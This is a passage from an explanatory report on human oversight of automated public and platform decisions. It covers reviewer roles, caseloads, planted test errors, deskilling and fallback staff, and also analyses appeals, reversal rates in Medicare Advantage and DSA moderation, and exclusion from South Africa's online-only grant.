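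In a government evaluation, however, 80% of job centres said the system should change, and 44% called it useless in their daily work. The national audit office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. Advisers apparently disagreed with the algorithm far more often than they overrode it.

The override rate also understates advisers' influence. Advisers sometimes chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so the computer recorded no override. This helped the person they were interviewing but left the employment service with false data. It also hid the disagreement from anyone who might have improved the tool.

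Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, points out that earlier research on oversight focused on the limits of human thinking. She finds that policy, organisation, professional practice and technology all shaped what frontline staff could do in the Polish system. The advisers may well have had some automation bias too, but training them to resist it would not have given them more time or lifted a manager's ban.

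### Blame without power

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three of the four conditions for moral responsibility. By their account, a reviewer who could not change the outcome, did not know enough or was not in control of her own actions is not responsible for the result. Organisations may blame her anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

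In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators faulted both her and Uber, which had done too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She could have braked, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do badly.

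Lack of power may also change how overseers see their work. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. If reviewers of automated decisions feel the same way, they have little reason to look for errors.

The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the root cause of a failure. When a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. This doesn't excuse a reviewer who had the time and documents to check a file but approved it without opening it. The organisation can only tell these cases apart if it records caseloads and what reviewers had on their screens.

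### Case reviewers, system watchers and compliance staff

Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, add a compliance layer to the real-time and systemic oversight described earlier. In a benefits agency, the three layers might look like this:

| Layer | Staff | What they examine | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Case reviewers | One claim, before the decision takes effect | That decision |
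| Systemic | Analysts, developers and experienced caseworkers | Error rates, overrides and complaints across many claims | The rules, model, thresholds or scope of the system |
| Compliance | Legal and compliance staff | Whether the agency meets its legal and contractual duties | The agency's practice, by requiring a correction |

The layers have to pass information to each other. Suppose a reviewer finds three self-employed claimants in one week whose recorded income is exactly double what their accounts show. She corrects the three claims and reports the pattern. The systemic team pulls 200 similar claims, finds that a data supplier has started sending each record twice, and stops automating those claims until the supplier fixes the fault. Compliance staff then check that the agency reopens the claims it has already decided wrongly. If the reviewer had not reported the pattern, she would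 have gone on correcting the same error one claim at a time until the team found it in the monthly audit, perhaps weeks later.

One person can hold two of these roles. A radiologist, for example, may correct a report and also tell the systemic team about a recurring fault. It can be riskier for two people to share one role, because each may leave the work to the other. Australia's unlawful payment cancellations continued partly for this reason. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors what, how they assess a risk, who decides and what they may do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found this risk between two people who were both formally responsible for oversight.

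### A sample role

The role below is for a case reviewer at an invented agency that makes 20,000 decisions a month and refers 10% of them to staff. Much of the role follows the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess their arrangements. The numbers and deadlines are illustrative.

| Part of the role | Terms |
|---|---|
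| Duties | Decide the claims that the software refers, and report any pattern that suggests a fault |
| Powers | Change any decision, put it on hold, or ask the claimant or an employer for evidence, without a manager's approval |
| Caseload | At most 20 claims a day, three days a week, with no other tasks on those days |
| Other work | One day a week deciding new claims entirely by hand, and one day for training, telephone calls and following up reports |
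| Information shown | The original documents, the claimant's own statement, the current rule in plain language, the data the software used and where it came from, and a list of known faults |
| Escalation | A second reviewer for decisions that could do severe harm, a third if they disagree, and a named member of the systemic team for suspected faults, who must answer by the end of the next working day |
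| Authority to stop | May pause automated decisions for one type of claim, or for the whole system, until the systemic team has investigated |
| Protection | Managers may not count overrides or pauses against her, and an official outside her chain of command hears any complaint of reprisal |

A reviewer who decides 20 claims a day has about 20 minutes for each. If reviewers spend three-fifths of a 21-day working month on referrals, each can decide about 250. The agency therefore needs eight reviewers for its 2,000 referrals a month, and perhaps ten to cover leave and busy periods.

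Managers will probably be most reluctant to give reviewers the power to pause the whole system, because a nervous or mistaken reviewer could delay everybody's claim. At this agency, a needless one-day pause would delay about 950 decisions by a day. A fault that raises the error rate from 2% to 5% adds about 29 wrong decisions a day until someone stops it. Catching such a fault several days earlier justifies one needless pause, provided existing payments continue in the meantime. If reviewers pause the system every week, the agency could require two of them to agree.

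The EDPS also suggests performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. These are useful to the systemic team, but setting individual reviewers a target for overrides would be a mistake, because a reviewer who was short of the target could meet it by changing correct decisions.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

Agencies can choose from several techniques, and the evidence for them is uneven.

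A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the system's. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for some time before deciding partly reduced the influence of the machine's answer, although they liked the system less. The main drawback is cost, because the reviewer has to do the whole job without the software's help. An agency could reserve the technique for decisions with severe consequences and a random sample of the rest. It could also use the sample to measure automation bias. If a reviewer's first answer was right in 50 cases where the system was wrong, and she switched to the system's answer in 15 of them, its influence made her miss 30% of the errors she would have caught on her own.

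Planting errors among real cases can counter the boredom of looking for something rare. Airport scanners do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags at unpredictable times. The screener learns immediately whether she caught them. A benefits agency could do the same with made-up claims that contain errors. If a reviewer sees about two real errors a week, adding four planted ones would triple the number she could find. After ten weeks she would have seen 40 planted errors. If she had caught 24, her sensitivity, or the share of errors she catches, would be about 60%, with a plausible range of 43% to 75%.

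That figure applies only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. It also doesn't measure how often the reviewer wrongly changes correct decisions, so the agency still has to audit her overrides. The EDPS accepts planted errors only where they do not harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals, so a planted decision must never reach a real claimant.

Time pressure worsens automation bias, according to a 2017 paper on aviation that the EDPS cites. A limit on caseload removes the reason to hurry. It is better than a minimum review time, during which the approval button does not work, because a reviewer can wait that out while reading something else and may then feel that she has done her duty. The agency can still use recorded review times as a warning. For example, a median approval time of 40 seconds for a 12-page file suggests that many reviewers are not reading the whole file.

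Written reasons for overrides help the systemic team find faults, but they can also discourage overrides. Polish advisers had to justify their choice only when they disagreed with the computer, so agreeing was always less work. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers may leave a wrong decision alone if they have to file a report after an override and doubt they can explain it well. The agency can even out the effort by asking for one line of reasons in every severe case and a random tenth of the others, whichever way the reviewer decides.

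Written reasons are useful even when a reviewer agrees with the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Written reasons would help to show how often the officers had checked the recommendation before following it.

The EDPS recommends rotating staff between tasks so that they do not review out of habit. This is plausible, but rotation can also move people away from the subject they know. In the sample role, the reviewer spends one day a week deciding similar claims from the beginning, which changes the task without changing the subject.

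### Two reviewers

For decisions with severe consequences, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently. How much this helps depends on what happens when they disagree. Take reviewers like the one in the earlier examples, who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule for changing a decision | Wrong after review, per 1,000 routine decisions (10 wrong before) | Wrong after review, per 1,000 referred cases (200 wrong before) |
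|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 54 | 120 |
| Either of two reviewers can change it | 98 | 110 |
| Both must agree to change it | 9 | 130 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 11 | 76 |

A third reviewer gives by far the best result for referred cases, and would have to read only about 170 of the 1,000. For routine decisions, requiring two reviewers to agree does slightly more good than harm, but 2,000 readings to remove one error is a very poor use of staff.

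Real reviewers share training, instructions and sometimes the same faulty record, so the gains will be smaller. The gains shrink further if the second reviewer sees what the first decided, because she may defer to a colleague as she might to a machine. The EDPS describes both this arrangement and parallel review, in which neither reviewer sees the other's answer, and notes that parallel review encourages independent thinking.

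### Showing the source records

Showing reviewers an explanation of the system's reasoning can make their decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited, easily understood explanation. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is difficult and the explanation is simple. An agency should therefore test an explanation on its own reviewers and include some wrong outputs in the test.

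Source records can show a reviewer that the system is wrong. A reviewer may accept the explanation that a claim failed because income was £1,900 unless they see that the payslip shows £900. The screen should put the two figures side by side and show which document or supplier each came from. The EDPS adds that override controls should be easy to reach and that the screen should hide sensitive data the reviewer does not need.

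### Making the work worth doing

People experienced in deciding cases do not automatically know how to oversee a machine. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with experience of marking student tests 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves, which left less than 15 seconds per answer, and they soon found this hopeless and frustrating.

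They then became more selective. Some looked at answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others looked for students who had narrowly failed, because an error there would matter most. Some picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. The groups wanted to know what their role was, how the AI reached its marks, and whether their work made a difference. They also wanted contact with other people. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, because it invites the user to mark everything again. The study did not test whether the screens they designed would help anyone find more errors.

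In a later and longer study of real oversight work, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but found the task repetitive. They did not know whether their comments changed anything, and they disagreed about how the assistant ought to behave. One tutor noticed having treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another.

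In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to read, and seven of the eight valued it. A page for sharing odd or interesting chats gave them a sense of community. They could also save chats, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. The tutors still doubted that their work had much effect, because their later comments led to no further changes. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot fix this if nobody acts on what reviewers report.

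The study involved only eight tutors at one university and did not measure how many errors they caught. Its practical lesson is still easy to follow. When a reviewer reports a fault, someone should tell her what they found and what they changed. The filter needs more caution, because tutors used it to find the most stimulating chats and some people in the earlier workshops chose the easiest answers. An agency that lets reviewers pick their files therefore still has to assign some at random.

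### How reviewers lose their skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. They install the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that a person cannot verify every step in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

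Bainbridge also argued that skills decline without use, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring may no longer be skilled when she has to take over. She gets less practice the better the system works, yet she takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation. According to the EDPS, the pilots in the 2009 Air France crash had relied on automated systems they did not understand well enough, which left them poorly prepared to fly the plane by hand when the systems failed.

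Evidence from medicine suggests that performance can fall quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

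The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole fall. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may instead have grown used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. The distinction matters to an employer because a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

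Lost skill is easier to make up for in benefit decisions than in flying or colonoscopy, because a caseworker can look up a forgotten rule or ask a colleague. The loss is therefore likely to appear as slower work and a failure to notice when something in a file is odd. New staff are a bigger worry if software already decides the simple claims they would have learned on. An agency could have each new reviewer decide a few hundred ordinary claims by hand before reviewing any of the system's decisions.

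### Enough people to switch the system off

The invented agency decides 20,000 claims a month. At half an hour each, deciding them all by hand would take 10,000 hours, or about 71 people each spending 140 hours a month on claims. Its ten reviewers could decide 2,800 claims, or 14%.

The agency can keep a reserve of trained staff, which would be less wasteful than employing 61 more people to wait for a failure. Suppose 40 employees in other departments used to decide claims, and each still decides ten a month by hand, which takes five hours. In an emergency, these 40 and the ten reviewers could decide 14,000 claims a month, or 70% of the total, if the other departments released them. The agency would have to rank the rest by urgency, starting with people who have no other income, and continue existing payments without a new decision.

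The reserve's practice claims come to 400 a month, as many as in the audit sample described earlier. If the reserve decides the audit cases without seeing the system's answers, the same 200 hours will cover both practice and auditing. But less practised auditors will make more mistakes. If they wrongly disagree with the system in 3% of cases, they will add about 12 false errors to the 8 real ones, and an alarm set at 15 will go off in most months. An experienced caseworker should therefore check each disagreement before it counts as an error, which will take about ten hours a month for around 20 files.

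Ten claims a month may not be enough practice. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well staff decide without the system, and the agency can raise the number of claims if accuracy or speed falls.

Besides people, the fallback needs up-to-date written rules, a way to calculate an award, and access to claimants' records when the main software is down. The agency could find out what is missing by running a drill for one day every quarter, in which it switches off automation for one type of claim and the reserve decides whatever arrives. If the claims take an hour each instead of half an hour, the reserve and reviewers could handle only 7,000 a month, and the agency should find that out before a real fault forces it to stop using automation.

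## How appeals bring a decision before a person

Monitoring, referral and routine review all depend on the organisation noticing that something may be wrong. An appeal starts with the affected person, who often knows something that isn't in the file. But this person has to do the work, and most people who receive a harmful decision never appeal.

### From notice to request

To appeal, people first need to be notified that there is a decision, that software made it, and where they can object. Knowing that software made the decision helps them work out which mistakes to look for, such as a wrong figure from a data supplier. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress.

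Platforms' reports about automation can be unreliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements about moderation decisions that eight platforms filed in an EU database in the second half of 2025. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but labelled no decisions as fully automated. A notice also fails if nobody sees it, as when Michigan sent questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking.

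The notice then has to give reasons that the recipient can use. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two kinds of explanation. Advice such as "pay off a loan and apply again" helps with the next application but takes for granted that this refusal was right. To contest the refusal, the person needs to know what it was based on. If the letter gives the claimant's income as £1,900 and names the employer as the source, a claimant whose payslip shows £900 can see the error. She shouldn't have to prove her whole case to get a review. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough.

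In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) studied 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Of the concluded cases, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. This difference probably exaggerates the value of evidence. People with weak cases seldom go to court, and in borderline cases Stewart counted challengers as having evidence if they could make specific, testable claims, which is easier when the case is strong. Stewart proposes letting people test the system with changed inputs. The claimant above could enter £900 and see whether the refusal became an award.

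Next she has to make the request, often while ill or short of money. Patients who appealed against the refusal of a nursing-facility stay typically waited six days for an answer, and 17% waited ten or more, according to *ICYMI*, from the American nursing-home industry association AHCA/NCAL. Some organisations also penalise people who appeal too often. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. Such penalties may deter people with good cases as well as bad ones.

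Language models have made appeals easier to write, which helps people who could not have written one alone. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the models have also drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. This extra work lengthens the queue for everyone.

### The second look and the remedy

Like any other reviewer, the person who hears an appeal needs the original documents, the power to change the result and enough time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analysed 27 appeals at an e-commerce company and found that reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps when they overturned a decision and 2.0 when they did not. This is only weak evidence that more investigation leads to more reversals, because the sample is small and a promising appeal may itself prompt more investigation. Still,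 an agency that allows five minutes per appeal should expect to uphold some decisions that it would otherwise have changed.

The reviewer also has to accept new evidence. Many refusals are reasonable given the original file, but a missing medical report later shows they were wrong. An appeal limited to checking whether the software followed its rules cannot correct these refusals.

Under the DSA, a user can take a dispute to an independent body, but the platform does not have to follow its decision, so winning may change nothing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) describes more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

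An appeal can also be too narrow a remedy, because it can correct one decision and leave the insurer free to make the next one in the same way. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which campaigns for patients, repeats an account from the head of a nursing-home chain. He said he had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and that they won every time.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

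Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Appeals come from 100 (10%) of the people wrongly refused and 180 (2%) of the 9,000 rightly refused. Reviewers decide all 280 appeals correctly and reverse 100 refusals. The reversal rate is 36%, while the error rate among all refusals is 10%. The other 900 people wrongly refused still don't have the money they are legally owed.

If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b the share of rightly refused people who appeal, perfect review gives

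reversal rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

This equals the error rate only if both groups appeal equally often. Otherwise, very different situations can produce the same figure:

| Wrong refusals per 10,000 | Wrongly refused who appeal | Rightly refused who appeal | Appeals | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 280 | 36% | 900 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 560 | 36% | 1,800 |
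| 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 1,400 | 36% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% | 118 | 85% | 900 |

In the last row, hopeless appeals have almost disappeared. The same 900 people remain wrongly refused, but the reversal rate now looks either alarming or like proof of a generous appeals process.

Reviewers' mistakes distort the rate further. If reviewers grant only 40 of the 100 deserving appeals, the rate drops to 14% and the agency appears more accurate, although 960 wrong refusals stand. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) warn about this incentive to grant fewer appeals. They work at Meta, which handles millions of such complaints.

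The number of decisions that reviewers rightly reverse on the original evidence is a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, regardless of who chose to appeal. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. Even if a third of the reversals were mistaken or came from new evidence, more than 31,000 removals were wrong, and the promise allowed only 30,000. A small number of reversals doesn't show that errors are rare, because people who were wrongly treated may not have appealed.

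To find out how well appeals correct errors, an agency has to compare their results with an audit. Suppose it issues 10,000 refusals and reverses 100 on appeal. If auditors decide a random sample of the refusals again and find 10% wrong, the agency can estimate that about 1,000 of the 10,000 were wrong and that appeals corrected about a tenth of those errors.

### What the figures show

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for older and disabled Americans, financed largely by the government. Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers changed 80.7% of the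 decisions appealed. Insurers therefore changed roughly 380,000 decisions, while nobody challenged roughly 3.6 million denials. The data can't show how many of those 3.6 million were wrong.

The newest figure, a 67% reversal rate for 2025, comes from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). It does not show that insurers improved, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers also do not have to publish how many appeals they received.

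The rates vary widely by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the results of two investigations by the US health department's inspector general:

| Care after a hospital stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
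| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

People appealed least often where they had the best chance of winning. This could mean that only those with the strongest cases appealed, or that insurers were refusing nursing care almost indiscriminately and most patients gave up. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the inspector general's report on nursing facilities, takes the second possibility seriously and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. Missing paperwork could explain some of the reversals, though it would be surprising if it explained 95%.

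The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that, under the DSA, users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30%. For the second half of 2025, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of these cases, ranging from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the retailer SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the results.

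The reversal rate is a misleading measure of a platform's errors, although Maynard calls it the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of the complaints it decided, yet it reports a precision of 97.6% for its automated moderation, which implies that 2.4% of removals are wrong. Both figures could be true if users complain mainly about wrongful removals. But TikTok's reversals, about 7.1 million, equal 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its rules. That is slightly above 2.4%, so either the reported precision is too high or the two figures cover different decisions. The second is more likely, because complaints can also concern older removals or posts that TikTok left up.

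Far more is known about automation at TikTok than in Medicare Advantage. TikTok labels about 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest labels 99% of its decisions as partly automated in the EU database but reports very high levels of full automation elsewhere. American insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, and their median response time is about a day, but their published data do not separate denials by software from denials by staff. The Medicare figures are therefore weak evidence of how often software is wrong, though they are good evidence of how people use appeals.

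### Who appeals

Property tax records provide the best evidence on who appeals, because they cover every home. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a machine-learning model estimates the home values used to set tax bills. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) analysed 3.7 million annual valuations from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13% of them to the county assessor, and half of those appeals lowered the value.

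Owners of more expensive homes appealed and won more often. Among similar types of homes in the same township, owners of a home worth 2.7 times as much were 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal, and their appeals were 23 points more likely to succeed. In neighbourhoods where all residents were Black or Hispanic, the appeal rate was about 5 points lower than in those with no Black or Hispanic residents, and appellants were 12 points less likely to hire a professional. But they were 8 points more likely to win, perhaps because they appealed only when their homes were obviously overvalued.

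The model still tended to overvalue cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so the owners with the most reason to appeal were the least likely to do so. Liu could not tell which of the owners who did not appeal had overvalued homes, and appeals hardly changed the overall pattern because most reductions were small. Still, the finding suggests that agencies should not assume people who don't appeal agree with the decision.

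People also need access to help with appeals. In Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, a patient can ask for a state hearing after an insurer's refusal. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* found that these hearings can be difficult to navigate and that patients appealed only a small portion of denials. In Europe, organisations can bring disputes in bulk. Appeals Centre Europe describes disputes brought by three groups, which won 68% of the cases in which the centre could examine the content. Few individual users would have had the time to pursue these cases.

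### Internal review and independent tribunals

Internal review is quick and cheap, and the reviewer already has the file. It can also handle very large numbers of cases. In the second half of 2025, users took only about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. But internal reviewers share the organisation's training, rulebook and interests. If the organisation has misread the law, they will probably misread it in the same way.

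An independent tribunal can reject the agency's reading of the law, and its decision is usually binding. However, tribunals are slower and depend on the agency for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes with online platforms, took 65 days on average. In 72% of its decisions, the centre found for the user by default, without examining the case, because the platform had not supplied the disputed content.

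Default decisions also make the outside bodies' reversal rates hard to compare. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine, or 88% if defaults are counted. Maynard's figure for all outside bodies, 85.5%, probably includes many defaults too. The centre overturned only 35% of the account suspensions it could examine, of which there were fewer than 150.

The prospect of outside review can improve internal review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and the subsidised private insurance market have no such automatic medical review, and insurers there reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials respectively in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare insurers review a case more carefully when an outsider will see it next. KFF's explanation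 is that losing before the independent reviewer harms a plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals can still deny freely and reverse the denial for anyone who appeals. Outside review would then help the people who appeal without improving the insurer's first decisions.

### Correcting cases that nobody appealed

In the example of 10,000 refusals, suppose the software had misread monthly pay as weekly for 30 of the 100 successful appellants. If one in ten affected people appealed, about 300 claimants have this problem. The agency can search its records for everyone paid monthly whose income the software multiplied as if it were weekly, have staff check the matches, and pay the other 270 without waiting for them to appeal. The number of uncorrected wrong refusals then falls from 900 to 630.

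This requires reviewers to record the cause of each reversal in a searchable form. "Monthly pay read as weekly" is specific enough to start a search, unlike "appeal allowed". Some errors can't be found by searching. If a claimant won because she explained that her brother had moved out, no database query will find others in her position.

Organisations often deal only with the individual case that was appealed. Robodebt's managers did this when the tribunal set debts aside, and correcting everyone's debts would have cost far more. Appeals Centre Europe rules only on the disputes brought to it. After a football match in March 2026, it examined 20 racist Instagram comments about players and found that all of them broke the platform's rules. Several remained online, however, and hundreds of similar disputes were waiting. The inspector general's nursing-facility report recommends that regulators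 fix the breakdowns in insurers' first reviews, which would also help patients who never appeal. The regulator neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

### Automatic review or review on request

An agency could instead have a person review every refusal automatically. Take the reviewer from the earlier examples, who corrects 60% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones, and allow half an hour per case:

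| | Cases reviewed | Staff hours | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 280 | 140 | 60 | 9 | 949 |
| Every refusal | 10,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 |

Reviewing every refusal takes 36 times as many hours as review on request and leaves only about 10% fewer wrong decisions. But the remaining mistakes are less harmful, because the 450 spoiled decisions are payments to ineligible people. If, as before, a wrong refusal costs £900, a wrong payment £150 and a review £15, reviewing every refusal costs £150,000 and prevents a net £472,500 of harm. Review on request costs £4,200 and prevents about £53,000. At these costs, reviewing every refusal is worthwhile if more than about 4% of them are wrong. Below that, the agency would do better to spend the time on audits and on making appeals easier.

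The strongest reason for automatic review is that it reaches people who are too ill, frightened or badly informed to appeal. Its main weakness is that the reviewer usually sees the same file as the software, whereas an appeal adds the claimant's own account. An automatic review should therefore include a telephone call or at least a specific question to the claimant, or it may become a formality. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5–10% of draft decisions for an extra quality check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

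In Medicare Advantage, the first appeal is on request, the second is automatic, and the regulator checks a sample of denials every year. Few cases reach the automatic stage because it covers only appeals that the insurer has rejected. In 2024, nobody appealed 88.5% of denials, and insurers fully upheld about 2% of all denials on appeal. Automatic review would do more good if it came straight after the first refusal for the types of care with the worst record. Nursing-facility stays are an obvious candidate, since a patient refused one may have to remain in hospital during the appeal.

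## Serving people who cannot use the digital service

Someone who cannot complete the online form gets no decision, so they have nothing to appeal, and the agency may never learn that they tried. Non-digital channels are meant to let such people apply, send evidence and appeal.

### Who is excluded

Scott's *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net* (2026) points out that digital access requires a working phone, an internet connection, data, a language the service offers, digital skills and time. The Council of Europe's *Accessibility and Quality of Care* adds that older and disabled people may struggle with chatbots as well as forms. Others can use forms but are afraid to because a mistake could lead to a debt or an accusation of fraud.

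Lack of an internet connection is now a small part of the problem in rich countries. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 93% of EU households had internet access in 2023, but only 56% of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills, ranging from 82% in Finland to 28% in Romania. Basic skills means managing tasks in all five areas that Eurostat tests, so many of the other 44% could still fill in a benefit form. But the skills figures leave out everyone over 74.

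An identity check can exclude people who have a phone and know how to use it. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote face check for some grant applicants. The check required a newer type of identity card, a high-quality photograph and access to the phone number used in the application. One interviewee had changed numbers since applying.

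Exclusion from a digital service can be lasting, as for someone who never learned to read, or temporary, as for someone whose phone is being repaired for two weeks. Suppose 5% of people can never use a service, and 2% of the rest are locked out in the month they need it. Almost 7% are then excluded in total, and a list of permanently exempt people would miss more than a quarter of them. An agency should therefore open its other channels to anyone who asks, without requiring proof.

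### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month. In April 2022 new regulations made an online form the only way to apply, although the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) accepts applications for its other grants in person.

Software then vets each applicant by searching government databases on identity, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and by checking with banks whether more than R624 entered the applicant's account that month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for somebody else. One applicant's mother sewed clothes for church members and was paid through the applicant's account.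 Applicants could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence, and the appeal repeated the same checks.

Context's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?* describes Brenda Mtshali, a 58-year-old widow who sells tomatoes in Soweto. The system rejected her more than half a dozen times because it had identified a "means income source". She thought it was counting occasional loans from relatives, but it sometimes rejected her when she had received no extra money. She travelled to the local SASSA office several times, and staff told her to appeal online.

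Howson and colleagues surveyed poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one of three months. Among those who had never received it, a quarter had not applied, and the researchers judged that about 70% of these non-applicants were eligible. Lack of information was at least as big an obstacle as lack of equipment: 23% of the non-applicants thought they did not qualify, 18% did not know how to apply and 15% had no device.

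Context reports from the same research that 89.7% of eligible people went without the grant. The survey left out everyone who had received the grant in all three months, so this figure is not an error rate for the system. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which took the government to court over the grant. Their comparison of reasons is more informative. SASSA gave another source of income as the reason for 71% of rejections, but the researchers judged from what people reported that only 24% had sufficient means.

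The number of people kept out by the online-only rule is hard to estimate. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, but the government tightened the income test at the same time. After it raised the income limit to R624, applications recovered to 14 million by March 2023, even though people could still apply only online, so the stricter test probably explains most of the fall. People who could not apply at all may be missing from all of these figures.

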